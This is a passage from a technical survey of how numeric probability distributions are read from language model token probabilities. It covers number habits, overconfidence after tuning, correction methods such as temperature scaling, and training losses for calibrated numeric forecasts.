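| 18 | 18% | 12.6% | 18.5% | 4.1% |
| 19 | 12% | 8.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 5% | 33.5% | 0.4% | 77.8% |
| 21 | 3% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Mode | 17 | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| Median | 17 | 18 | 17 | 20 |
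| 80% interval | 15–19 | 15–20 | 16–18 | 17–20 |

The habit moves the mode by three degrees but the median by only one, and it extends the top of the 80 percent interval (from the 10 percent point to the 90 percent point) by a degree. Sharpening doesn't change the mode or the median, but it makes the interval too narrow: the good forecast gives 16–18 only a 62 percent chance. The combination is worse than either, because sharpening amplifies whatever is already most probable, so a temperature with a 5 percent chance in the good forecast ends up with 78 percent.

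A spike at a round number can be accurate, because some quantities, such as prices and speed limits, do cluster at round numbers. For a temperature, asking again in Fahrenheit can help distinguish a real peak from a number habit. If a spike at 20 °C reflects the model's estimate, the second distribution should peak at 68 °F. A peak at 70 °F would suggest a bias toward round numerals.

### Favourite numbers

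The clearest test of a number habit is a question that gives no reason to prefer any answer. Ansari's study of random integers computed the probability of every integer in five ranges, for open models of up to 8 billion parameters. It compared 16 base models with 33 combinations of a tuned model and a prompt format. For each group, the table gives the integer that was most often the most probable answer, and the probability on multiples of 10 divided by what a uniform choice would give them. The multiples of 10 exclude the top of the range, which gets low probability for other reasons.

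| Range | Favourite, tuned | Favourite, base | Multiples of 10, tuned | Multiples of 10, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3 (30 of 33) | 3 (13 of 16) | – | – |
| 1–10 | 7 (28 of 33) | 7 (11 of 16) | – | – |
| 1–20 | 14 (12 of 33) | 15 (5 of 16) | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| 1–30 | 17 (14 of 33) | 17 (6 of 16) | 0.06 | 1.12 |
| 1–100 | 42 (13 of 33) | 50 (4 of 16) | 0.00 | 0.92 |

Base models treat round numbers much like any others, while tuned models almost never choose a multiple of 10. Only the last row is based on many round numbers, since the 1–20 range has one eligible multiple of 10 and the 1–30 range has two. Tuned models also almost never return the first or last number in the range, while base models return them 0.3 to 0.6 times as often as an average number in between.

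Instruction tuning pushes different models toward different numbers, so one model's habits are a poor guide to another's. For the range 1–30, the probability of 17 was higher in the tuned model than in the base model in 10 of the 15 pairs, and lower in the other 5. In gemma-3-4b it rose from 0.03 to more than 0.999, but in Qwen3-1.7B it fell from 0.18 to 0.0004 as nearly all the probability moved to 15.

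People have similar habits. Ansari cites Kubovy and Psotka, who pooled four surveys in which 28 percent of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a digit. They suggested that people look for a number that seems spontaneous, which rules out the ends of the range. Reasoning models sometimes write out such a search. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) sampled six models in seven languages and read DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, which discussed dice, the current time and the digits of π. In about 60 percent of calls, the model wrote at some point that it was overcomplicating the task and simply picked a number, often mentioning well-known choices such as 42 or 73.

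The most probable number can also depend on small details of the prompt. Ansari asked Qwen3-8B for "a random integer" from 1 to 30, started the reply with "Answer:", and found a probability of 0.96 for 17. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked the same model for a number in that range but let it generate the text before the number. They found probabilities of 0.53 for 15 and 0.47 for 17.

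### Why estimates go the other way

Models heavily favour round numbers when they give estimates or advice. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had four GPT models divide money among 20 investment products for 1,000 invented clients. Between 89 and 100 percent of the allocations were multiples of 5 percent, compared with 20 percent if the models had used all whole percentages equally. When the models had to search the web first, the share fell to 63–69 percent for the GPT-5.4 family but only to 96 percent for GPT-4o. The drop may be because the portfolios became more diversified, which requires smaller allocations.

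Scores show the same pattern. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), Gondara, Novikova and colleagues had three models rate about 15,400 chatbot replies from 0 to 100. Each model used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, and multiples of 5 made up 75 percent of the scores from one model, 96 percent from another and 99.6 percent from the third. To measure how much of the scale was really in use, they computed the effective number of levels,

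$$D=\frac{1}{\sum_i f_i^2}$$

where $f_i$ is the share of replies that got score $i$. A model that used ten scores equally often would have $D=10$. The three models had values from 7.0 to 9.9, so the scale was worth about as much as one with seven to ten equally used steps.

These were the models' single most probable scores. A readout of the same answers could reveal finer differences, as it did in Guo and colleagues' forecasts. But if most of the probability lies on multiples of 5, the distribution will still have spikes at those values. Its median and the ends of its intervals will then nearly always be multiples of 5, although its mean can take any value.

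The two tasks probably distort the readout in opposite directions because people choose numbers differently in them. People avoid 50 when inventing a random number because it looks deliberate, but they write 50 when estimating attendance at a meeting because 47 would sound too precise. A model trained on human text and human ratings could learn both habits. This explanation is a conjecture, and Ansari didn't test whether the models' instruction-tuning data contain such habits. The studies of random numbers, portfolios and scores also used different models.

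If the explanation is right, a random-number prompt can't measure the habit that distorts a forecast. For example, a model might avoid 20 when asked for a random number but put too much probability on 20 when forecasting a temperature.

### Where a preference sits in the network

Huang and Liu looked for single neurons (individual intermediate values that a layer of the network computes) that control the choice of number. They found one in a late layer of Qwen3-4B. When they set it to zero while the model chose a number from 1 to 40, the share of replies that were 17 rose from 2 to 77 percent over 16 new wordings of the request. Zeroing any of 100 random neurons with output weights of the same overall size raised the probability of 17 by at most 0.003.

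In another experiment, they changed the same neuron only at the last position before the answer. The model still wrote "1" first, but then wrote "5" instead of "7". The edit had ended before the model processed the "1", so its effect must have carried over in the network's stored intermediate results. This suggests the model has partly settled the second digit before it writes the first.

Two related Qwen models have neurons with a similarly strong effect, but the search found none that met its criteria in Qwen3-14B or GPT-OSS-20B. The experiments show how an edit changes a preference, but Huang and Liu do not explain how training created it.

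### Small leading digits

Base models also inherit habits from the frequency of numbers in text. In many collections of real-world figures, the first digit is $d$ with probability

$$P(d)=\log_{10}\!\left(1+\frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Under Benford's law, 30 percent of numbers start with 1 and under 5 percent start with 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found that digits in a 22-terabyte training corpus follow the law closely. They then tested six open models on arithmetic and similar problems, chosen so that each digit was equally common in the correct answers. The models wrote small digits too often. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12 percent of all digits instead of 10. The skew was much stronger among the first wrong digits in incorrect answers, which came close to following Benford's law.

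That pattern fits a model that falls back on common digits when it doesn't know the answer, which is also when someone is most likely to want a distribution. A bias in the first digit shifts a lot of probability. If a quantity is equally likely to be any whole number from 100 to 999, its mean is about 550. A readout with Benford's proportions for the first digit and uniform later digits would have a mean of about 394.

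Favouring small leading digits is sometimes reasonable. If a model has no information about a river except that its length is in kilometres, Benford's law is a sensible starting point. Favouring them distorts the readout when the context makes small leading digits unlikely, such as in a forecast for a city where the high is nearly always between 60 and 90°F.

Shao and colleagues traced the bias mainly to neurons in the later layers. Removing a few of these neurons corrected some of the wrong answers, which is evidence that the bias causes errors rather than just occurring alongside them.

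### Too narrow after tuning

Some of the evidence on overall width comes from forecasting. In 2023, Gruver and colleagues found that LLMTime made considerably worse forecasts with GPT-4 than with the older GPT-3, as measured by CRPS on eight real series. They described GPT-4 as much worse calibrated on noisy data and suspected that training on human feedback was the cause. But GPT-4's tokeniser also made it hard to write numbers as an unbroken stream of single digits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Their comparison of LLaMA-2 models was cleaner, and the chat versions typically forecast worse than base models of the same size.

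Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 models on questions that nobody could answer with certainty. Their software, folktexts, turns records from a US census survey into prompts. In the main task, the model reads ten facts about a person, such as age, and chooses between two lettered answers for the person's income, "below $50,000" and "above $50,000". The readout is the probability of one letter divided by the total for both. People who match on all ten facts can have different incomes, so a calibrated model should often be unsure.

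Base models were generally underconfident, with probabilities bunched around 0.5, while tuned models were overconfident and often gave probabilities near 0 or 1. Tuning moved Llama 3 70B from underconfident by 0.07 on average to overconfident by 0.22, but left its ability to rank people by income unchanged.

Cruz and colleagues asked each question with the answers in both orders and averaged the two results. This is a reasonable way to remove a preference for the letter A, but a model that gives A a probability of 0.8 whichever answer it labels will average exactly 0.5 for each answer. Some of the apparent uncertainty in base models may therefore come from a strong preference for one position.

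They also had the models state a probability as a number. The reply began with "0.", and the software took the two most probable tokens that followed. The table shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency across ten groups of predictions.

| Model | Answer letters | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (tuned) | 0.24 | 0.05 |
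| Mixtral 8x22B (tuned) | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (base) | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 70B (tuned) | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B (base) | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Stating a probability improved calibration for most tuned models on all five prediction tasks, but results for base models were mixed. On four of the five tasks, the stated probabilities were slightly worse than the readout at ranking people, so the readout contained information missing from the stated probabilities.

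### When the prompt fixes the odds

With census data, the correct probability for any one person is unknown. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, avoided this problem by putting the odds in the prompt. In one example, the prompt describes someone reaching blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to complete the last sentence with a colour. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7 percent, when the correct probability is about 50 percent.

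They tested 12 models on problems about colours, on other short stories, and on drawing a whole number uniformly from a stated range. For eight of the models, they could compare the base and tuned versions. The next table, calculated from their averages, shows the entropy of the models' distributions in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a distribution that puts all its probability on one answer has 0.

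| Problems | Correct | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Short stories | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Uniform numbers | 2.27 | 2.44 | 1.25 |

The base models had about the right amount of uncertainty on average, and tuning removed roughly half of it. But entropy measures only the spread, so a distribution can have the right entropy and still put its probability on the wrong options. The base models put only 0.30 to 0.54 of their probability on the two permitted colours, so tuning made the replies more valid as well as more concentrated.

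None of the 12 tuned models did well. On the colours and the short stories, they all did worse than a simple rule that always gives 70 percent to the more numerous option. Irrelevant details often affected the models' answers more than the counts did. For example, GPT-4o mini tended to pick the more numerous colour when the prompt listed white first, but the first-listed colour when white came second.

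Newer models have the same problem. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model for the outcomes of familiar chance events and read the top 20 logprobs. GPT-4.1 gave "heads" a probability of 0.999 when asked to flip a fair coin. When asked to roll a fair die, it answered 4 every time, with an average probability of 0.92 instead of the correct 0.17. Leaving out the word "fair" raised GPT-4.1's figure for the die to 0.96 but lowered DeepSeek's from 0.59 to 0.30. Both models could state the correct odds in words, as could the models in Meister and colleagues' coin test.

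If a prompt asks for one coin flip, "heads" is a valid answer, so whether a model that always says "heads" has made an error depends on what its probabilities should represent. The error is clearer when the prompt requires randomness and gives a reason for it. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. In 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one of the servers only about 0.1 percent of the time. An attacker who noticed this and targeted that server would succeed about 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if the choice were random.

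They also read token probabilities for a random digit from 0 to 9, with reasoning switched off. The base version of OLMo3-7B gave each digit a probability between 5.7 and 13.6 percent. The reasoning version gave 69 percent to 3 and 15 percent to 7.

Number habits can even create peaks that the requested distribution doesn't have. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B for draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the answers clustered around −0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0. Perhaps 0 seems too obvious to be random, like 50 on a 100-point scale. Taken at face value, the two peaks would look like a forecast of two separate outcomes.

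### Why rewards favour a single answer

Base training and reward training have different optimal distributions. Suppose that in a given context, answer $i$ follows with frequency $q_i$ and the model gives it probability $p_i$. Base training minimises the average logarithmic score. Because this score is strictly proper, the optimum is $p_i=q_i$ for every answer. Training with rewards instead maximises the average reward,

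$$J=\sum_i p_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. The best policy is to put all the probability on the answer with the highest reward, as with Wagner and Abend's coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. If a correct prediction earns 1 point, a model that predicts heads and tails in those proportions earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points on average. One that always predicts heads earns 0.60.

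The logits move towards that solution step by step. Raising the logit $z_i$ changes the average reward at the rate

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=p_i\,(r_i-J)$$

so training raises the logits of answers that earn more than the current average and lowers the others. As the average improves, fewer answers beat it, until only the best is left.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which slows this process. If the starting probabilities are $q_i$ and the penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model) has weight $\beta$, the optimum becomes

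$$p_i\propto q_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}$$

For the coin, the average rewards for predicting heads and tails are 0.6 and 0.4. The probability of "heads" rises from 0.60 to 0.92 with $\beta=0.1$, and to 0.99 with $\beta=0.05$. With a weak penalty, the distribution can therefore collapse almost completely even when the starting model was perfectly calibrated.

When the task is to pick a random integer, every valid answer should get the same reward, so under the formula, tuning should not shift probability towards any one of them. But small preferences among human or model raters, or chance differences in which answers get rated, could still make a tuned model favour particular numbers. That would fit Ansari's finding that tuned models concentrate on different numbers.

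Rewards may not be the only cause. Lovering and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same collapse after training on example replies. One likely reason is that such data usually has only one reply per request, so repeated training teaches the model to reproduce that reply rather than the range of replies people might have given. The comparisons of base and tuned models cover all training after the base stage, so they can't show how much each step contributes.

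The same reasoning may explain why stated probabilities were more reliable in the census study. Even if a tuned model puts nearly all its probability on the text "0.70", that text still gives a 30 percent chance of being wrong. With a single-letter answer, uncertainty can appear only as probability spread over both letters, and rewards for correct answers train the model not to spread it.

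## Can the distortion be corrected or trained away?

The easiest remedies use a formula to adjust the distribution after it has been read from the model, and need only some questions with known answers, while the most thorough ones retrain the model on thousands of examples.

### Temperature scaling

An overconfident model's probabilities are too far apart. Temperature scaling brings them closer together by raising them all to the same power and rescaling:

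$$P_T(y)=\frac{P(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'}P(y')^{1/T}}$$

One example by Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, starts from the probabilities 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. Suppose they belong to highs of 18, 19 and 20 degrees:

| High (°C) | $T=1$ | $T=2$ | $T=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 19 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

Before temperature scaling, 20 is ten times as probable as 19. At $T=2$ the ratio is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, and at $T=10$ it is about 1.3. Scaling raises the original ratio to the power $1/T$, which keeps it above 1 at any positive temperature, so 19 can never become more probable than 20. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes the most probable answer. A linear correction that can remove a false peak can therefore also remove a correct one.

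To fit the temperature, one computes readouts for questions with known answers and picks the $T$ with the best average log score. A single parameter is hard to overfit, but if the most probable answer is right on every calibration question, the best temperature is zero and the corrected model is always certain. A small set of easy questions can produce this result, and requiring $T\ge 1$ prevents it.

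A model's tendency to favor particular numbers is a bigger problem. The invented model from earlier was overconfident and also wrote "20" too often. The last row gives the expected log score if the highs follow the good forecast (lower is better).

| High (°C) | Good forecast | Distorted readout | $T=3$ | $T=8.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6% | 0.2% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 12% | 1.2% | 8.4% | 11.6% |
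| 16 | 20% | 5.7% | 14.0% | 13.8% |
| 17 | 24% | 9.8% | 16.8% | 14.8% |
| 18 | 18% | 4.1% | 12.6% | 13.3% |
| 19 | 12% | 1.2% | 8.4% | 11.6% |
| 20 | 5% | 77.8% | 33.5% | 18.8% |
| 21 | 3% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| Log score | 1.91 | 3.42 | 2.15 | 2.04 |

A temperature of 3 exactly undoes the sharpening but doesn't remove the habit. If every calibration question looked like this one, the fitted temperature would be about 8.5, because temperature scaling can lower the probability of 20 further only by flattening the whole distribution. The result is barely better than a uniform guess over the eight values, which scores 2.08. So a very high fitted temperature may indicate a spike in the wrong place rather than extreme overconfidence.

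For numbers that span several tokens, applying the temperature to each token separately can give a different distribution from applying it to complete strings. Mattei and Loureiro give a two-token example in which raising the per-token temperature from $T=0.125$ to $T=0.5$ slightly narrows the distribution over complete strings, even though a higher temperature should widen it. The entropy falls from 1.075 to 1.053 nats. Applying the temperature to complete strings avoids this problem, and is impractical for ordinary text only because there are too many strings to sum over. A numeric readout usually has a few hundred possible strings, so one can compute their probabilities at $T=1$ and then apply the temperature to those probabilities.

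The formula can also be applied to a stated confidence, as in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026). With $T=2$, it takes the square root of the odds, so a stated 90 percent (9 to 1) becomes 75 percent (3 to 1). The correction doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so it can't help a system choose which questions to leave unanswered.

### Dividing out a number habit

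Removing a spike requires some estimate of how much probability a number gets regardless of the question. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, get one by asking the model for a random number on the same scale. The correction then divides the readout by that distribution:

$$\tilde P(y)\propto\frac{P(y)}{P_{\text{random}}(y)^{\lambda}}$$

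The strength $\lambda$ is set using examples with known scores. Unlike a temperature, this correction can reorder answers. Take the probabilities 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90 for 18, 19 and 20 again, with $\lambda=1$. If the random-number prompt gives these numbers probabilities of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90, the corrected values are 0.09, 0.55 and 0.36, making 19 the most probable. But if the model avoids 20 when asked for a random number, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the correction raises 20 from 0.90 to 0.98. This is a real risk because tuned models tend to avoid round numbers when asked for random ones and favour them in estimates.

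Asato and colleagues tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on four scoring tasks. They measured the bias with ten wordings of the random-number request, given either alone or after the scoring task's instructions. The table shows averages over the five models for the version with task instructions. Divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution from the human score, so lower is better.

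| Task | Rank correlation with humans, before → after | Divergence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot replies | 0.13 → 0.14 | 6.98 → 7.48 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.34 → 0.38 | 3.85 → 2.93 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.62 → 0.72 | 6.44 → 1.85 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.56 → 0.62 | 5.39 → 4.30 |

Most of the gain in correlation on sentence similarity comes from Llama, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while the other four models improved by 0.06 or less. The fall in divergence is more convincing because it occurred in all five models.

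The correction failed on the helpfulness task in the way the example suggests. Most models gave most replies a 3, although the most common human score was 4. They seldom chose 3 when asked for a random number, so the correction raised the probability of 3 even further. A divergence of about 7 is also very poor, equivalent to giving the correct score a typical probability of one in a thousand. The researchers ran everything at a temperature of 0.2, which may be part of the reason.

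A bias measured in one task doesn't carry over to another. Asato and colleagues found that the measured bias changed considerably when they added the task instructions and, for two models, when they moved to a scale from 1 to 5. Using 100 wordings instead of ten hardly changed it. Even the strength $\lambda$ transfers badly. When they allowed values up to 10 instead of 1, the average correlation on summaries fell from 0.38 to 0.31, because the values that worked best on the development examples did worse on the test examples.

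One of their baselines measures the bias on the task itself. It divides the readout by the model's average distribution over many texts and multiplies the result by the distribution of human scores. This lowered the average divergence on all four tasks, including helpfulness (to 5.13), but also slightly lowered the average rank correlation on all four. It looks like a safer choice than a random-number prompt for a forecaster who cares more about the distribution than the ranking and has many resolved questions of the same kind.

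### Learning a prompt for a frozen model

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that takes the place of words at the model's input. The vectors needn't correspond to any real words, so an optimiser can adjust them gradually while the model's weights stay fixed. With known cases $(x_i,y_i)$ and a measure of error $\ell$, the general recipe is

$$\hat s=\arg\min_s\sum_i \ell\big(P(\cdot\mid s,\;\text{the other cases},\;x_i),\;y_i\big)$$

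*Learning to Shift Numeric Predictive Densities for Uncertainty-Aware LLM Agents* (ICML 2026) uses leave-one-out training, where each case in turn serves as the question with its answer hidden. The paper applies it to scientific work in which every experiment is expensive and only a few results exist. The researchers kept Qwen3.5-9B frozen, learned a separate soft prompt for each small collection of results, and read out a density by scoring a grid of formatted numbers.

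The tests covered six tasks, in 12 combinations of task and collection. In 11 of the 12, the soft prompt reduced both the error of the density's mean and the density's Wasserstein distance from the true value, compared with the same frozen model given an ordinary prompt. The density's entropy usually ranked predictions by their error, so a wide density was a useful warning, although it wasn't calibrated.

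The choice of measure may partly explain that. The tasks are deterministic, so each question has a single true value, and the Wasserstein distance from a density to a single value is the average distance of its probability from that value. An unsure forecaster gets the lowest expected distance by putting all the probability on the median of their own distribution. A lower Wasserstein distance therefore shows that probability moved towards the true value, but the measure doesn't reward a spread that matches the forecaster's uncertainty.

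The width of a density matters when it is used to choose experiments. In a small pilot, the researchers used the densities to pick the next experiment, either by the highest mean or by expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far. The two rules behaved differently across tasks. Expected improvement depends on the upper tail, so an uncalibrated density can lead to the wrong candidates being chosen.

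### What ordinary training rewards

Training can also change the probabilities directly. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Summed over the tokens of a number, it equals the log score for the complete number. This score is strictly proper, which means that its expected value is best only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Suppose the answer is 19 in 60 percent of cases and 20 in the rest. A model that gives 19 a probability of 0.6 and 20 a probability of 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67, while a model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.98.

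Cross-entropy doesn't account for the distance between numbers, though. If the answer is 20, a model that splits its probability evenly between 20 and 19 has the same loss, 0.69, as one that splits it evenly between 20 and 90. The CRPS is 0.25 for the first forecast and 17.5 for the second. *From Pixels to Feelings* (2025) gives a single-digit example in which predicting 1 or 9 results in the same loss when the target is 2.

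Several training losses take numerical distance into account, but some of them are no longer minimised by the true probabilities. One example, described in *DEL* (2026), is Number Token Loss, which adds a penalty at each digit equal to a weight $\alpha$ times the average distance between the model's digits and the correct one. Suppose the true frequencies of a one-digit answer are 25 percent for 2, 50 percent for 5 and 25 percent for 8. With $\alpha=1$, the probabilities that minimise the total loss are about 12, 77 and 12 percent, because digits near the middle have a smaller expected penalty. The penalty also ignores place value, because it treats each digit separately. If the target is 20, a probability of 0.1 on "3" as the first digit adds 0.1 to the penalty, although it leads to numbers from 30 to 39. The same probability on "9" as the second digit adds 0.9, although 29 is closer to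 20 than any of those numbers.

*From Pixels to Feelings* instead uses soft labels, which give part of the target probability to neighbouring digits. A model that fits these labels optimally predicts the true distribution blurred by the same amount, so its forecasts are too wide. Either loss can be a good choice for someone who only needs a single best guess.

CRPS is both strictly proper and sensitive to distance, so it is the obvious candidate for training. Yan and colleagues compared it with cross-entropy by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 synthetic examples with exact answers. Cross-entropy did better even on CRPS (0.2165 against 0.2197, where lower is better), and its error in the cumulative distribution was about 40 percent lower. The CRPS loss used only two of 9,999 thresholds per example, which makes training noisier, and the comparison covers a single artificial task. Still, the result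 suggests that a loss doesn't need to include distance if there is enough data. When 19 and 20 both occur after similar prompts, cross-entropy trains the model to give probability to both.

Work on decoding-based regression, in which a network predicts a quantity by writing its digits, supports the same conclusion. Song and Bahri found that small digit decoders trained with plain cross-entropy predicted tabular data about as well as the usual networks that output a single number. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) applies the idea to predicting numerical properties of programs. A frozen language model reads the code, and only the decoder that writes the number is trained. This decoder uses much the same number format as Song and Bahri's, and a mask ensures that every output is a valid number.

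*Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) argues that cross-entropy ignores the value of the complete number, and uses reinforcement learning instead. This is risky if the goal is to read a distribution from the token probabilities, because rewarding closeness to the truth again favours a model that writes the same number every time it gets the same prompt.

### Labels that are rounded or cut off

Training data often contain rounded numbers, such as temperatures in whole degrees, and a lab may report only that a value is above the highest level it tested (a censored label). One can discard these reports or replace each with a representative number, but replacement can teach the model a new bias toward certain numbers. For example, if a model writes temperatures in tenths and every report of 18 becomes "18.0" in the training data, the model learns to end temperatures in ".0".

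Yan and colleagues train on the total probability of all values that fit the report. If $A$ is the set of those values, the loss is

$$-\log\sum_{y\in A}P(y)$$

For an exact label this is ordinary cross-entropy. For the rounded 18 it is the log score of the whole interval, so the model is free to divide the probability within it. Suppose a three-digit answer lies somewhere from 440 to 449. The loss then trains the first two digits and leaves the third alone. (With fixed-width numbers, the digits of the two endpoints are enough to compute the sum.)

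On synthetic data where about 10 percent of the labels were exact, the average error in the cumulative distribution was 7.0 thousandths with this loss, 15.9 when the researchers discarded the inexact labels, and 29.2 when they replaced them. With no exact labels, the error with this loss was still only 6.8. The models trained on replaced labels had large jumps near the centres of the rounding intervals, the kind of spike a readout should avoid.

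The advantage is smaller on real data. Yan and colleagues used 14,850 measurements of how strongly chemical compounds block a channel in the heart, and about 30 percent of these were bounds rather than exact values. The average log score per measurement (lower is better) was 4.68 with the new loss, 4.96 with replacement and 5.08 with discarding. On the exact measurements alone, discarding was slightly better, at 6.79 against 6.86.

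The method assumes that, for a given question, every value in the reported set was equally likely to lead to that report. Suppose a lab reports most high values as "above 30" but gives exact figures for the most extreme ones. Then "above 30" is evidence of a moderately high value, and the loss doesn't account for that evidence.

### Practising on known distributions

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) train models on requests for one random number from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean, so the correct probability of every answer is known. One version of the training turns these probabilities into targets for each token. If 18, 19 and 20 should have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the target for the first digit is 0.5 for "1" and 0.5 for "2", and after "1" it is 0.4 for "8" and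 0.6 for "9". The other version draws numbers from the distribution and trains on them with ordinary cross-entropy. With equal amounts of training, the two versions do equally well.

Twelve tuned models were tested on 12 kinds of distribution that weren't in the training data, including one with four peaks, and on new settings of the kinds that were. Tuning reduced the Wasserstein error by a median factor of two to four. No single temperature let an untrained model match its trained versions in both valid answers and fit. Even with the best temperature chosen for each prompt after seeing the results, only the smallest of the 12 untrained models beat its trained versions.

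The main drawback was that scores on school mathematics problems fell substantially, perhaps because the training consists of short answers without any reasoning. The prompts spell out the distribution, so the results show that a model can learn to follow stated odds. Baldelli and colleagues didn't test whether the training also improves forecasts of quantities whose odds nobody has stated.

### Training stated confidence

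A model can also learn to write a better number for its own confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have a model answer a question and then read the probabilities $q_i$ of the confidence tokens from 0 to 100. With $y=1$ for a correct answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one, the loss is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100}q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

This is the average squared error of the confidence values the model might write. If such answers are right 70 percent of the time, writing "70" has an expected loss of 0.21, while writing "60" or "80" has an expected loss of 0.22. The model therefore minimizes its loss by putting all the probability on "70". Li and colleagues prove this in general and treat it as the goal, since the user sees only the written number.

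This loss collapses the spread over the confidence tokens by design. The number 70 itself is the model's honest probability, and the token's probability of nearly 1 carries no information about the answer. The same loss applied to temperatures, with the actual high in place of $y$, would train the model to write the mean with certainty.

The method works well for improving stated confidence. The researchers trained on one set of questions and tested on that set and four others. The average calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model and from 0.44 to 0.19 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for a Qwen model.

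Proper scores can also serve as rewards. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained forecasters with several of them and tested the results on 965 new questions. Every version had lower squared error and calibration error than the original model. The version trained on the log score had the lowest calibration error, and the one trained on squared error was best at separating events that happened from those that didn't. The comparison between scores isn't quite fair, because one version generated about seven times as many tokens in training as another.

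### A correction or a new forecaster

Anyone who knows $T$ can reverse temperature scaling and recover the original probabilities. The scaling keeps the model's ranking of the answers, and the calibration questions determine only the degree of certainty.

Other corrections use more information from outside the model. One baseline, for example, divides by the model's average distribution and multiplies by the distribution of human scores. If the model gave every text the same distribution, this correction would return exactly the human frequencies. The result would look well calibrated, although none of its information came from the model. A useful check is to compare any corrected readout with a forecast that uses only the frequencies of past answers.

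A soft prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but it stores information about the known answers. Fitting a simple regression to the same few answers is one way to check how much the language model adds. If the regression predicts as well as the soft-prompted model, the improvement isn't evidence of what the model had learned before soft-prompt training.

Fine-tuning on real outcomes creates a new forecaster. After training on nearly 12,000 reports about compounds, Yan and colleagues' model has learned chemistry that the original may have lacked. Baldelli and colleagues' training is an exception because its examples contain no facts about weather or molecules. If it did improve forecasts, the knowledge behind them would have to come from the original model.

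A power company forecasting tomorrow's temperature can use whichever readout, raw or corrected, scores best on past days. Someone who wants to know what a particular model computes should report both readouts, along with the fitted values of $T$ and $\lambda$ and the questions used to fit them.

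## Is the resulting distribution what the model believes?

A readout gives the probability that a model would write each number. Calling these probabilities the model's beliefs needs further justification. Philosophers use the word credence for a degree of confidence in a proposition, such as "tomorrow's high will be above 20 degrees." *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out the difficulty that a language model's probabilities concern the next token, while a credence is the strength of a belief, and a stronger belief is harder to give up when contrary evidence arrives.

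Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it at least plausible that language models have credences, though they find the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that the usual experimental techniques may not track credences even if models have them.

### Estimating a distribution and giving an answer

Wagner and Abend argue that a readout can misrepresent an event even when the model's estimate of it is perfect. They distinguish distribution estimation, where the goal is to match the frequencies in the data, from response prediction, where the goal is to return one output that is right as often as possible. In their example of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, a perfect estimator gives heads a probability of 0.6, while a perfect predictor always outputs "heads".

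They then treat an answer as the work of a writer who has some belief about the event and some rule for turning that belief into words. The prompt makes some rules more likely than others. If $f$ stands for a rule, the probability of the answer $y$ is

$$P(y)=\sum_f P(f)\,P(f\text{ produces }y)$$

Suppose the writer correctly believes that a coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads. Half the time the writer names the likelier side, and the other half of the time says "heads" with 60 percent probability. The overall probability of "heads" as the answer is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, although the coin's actual chance of heads and the writer's belief are both 0.6.

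Token probabilities reliably match event probabilities only if the model's estimate is right and its answers come in proportion to that estimate. Otherwise they match only by luck, as the 0.8 above would for a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time. The second condition is harder to defend, because rewards for correct answers work against it.

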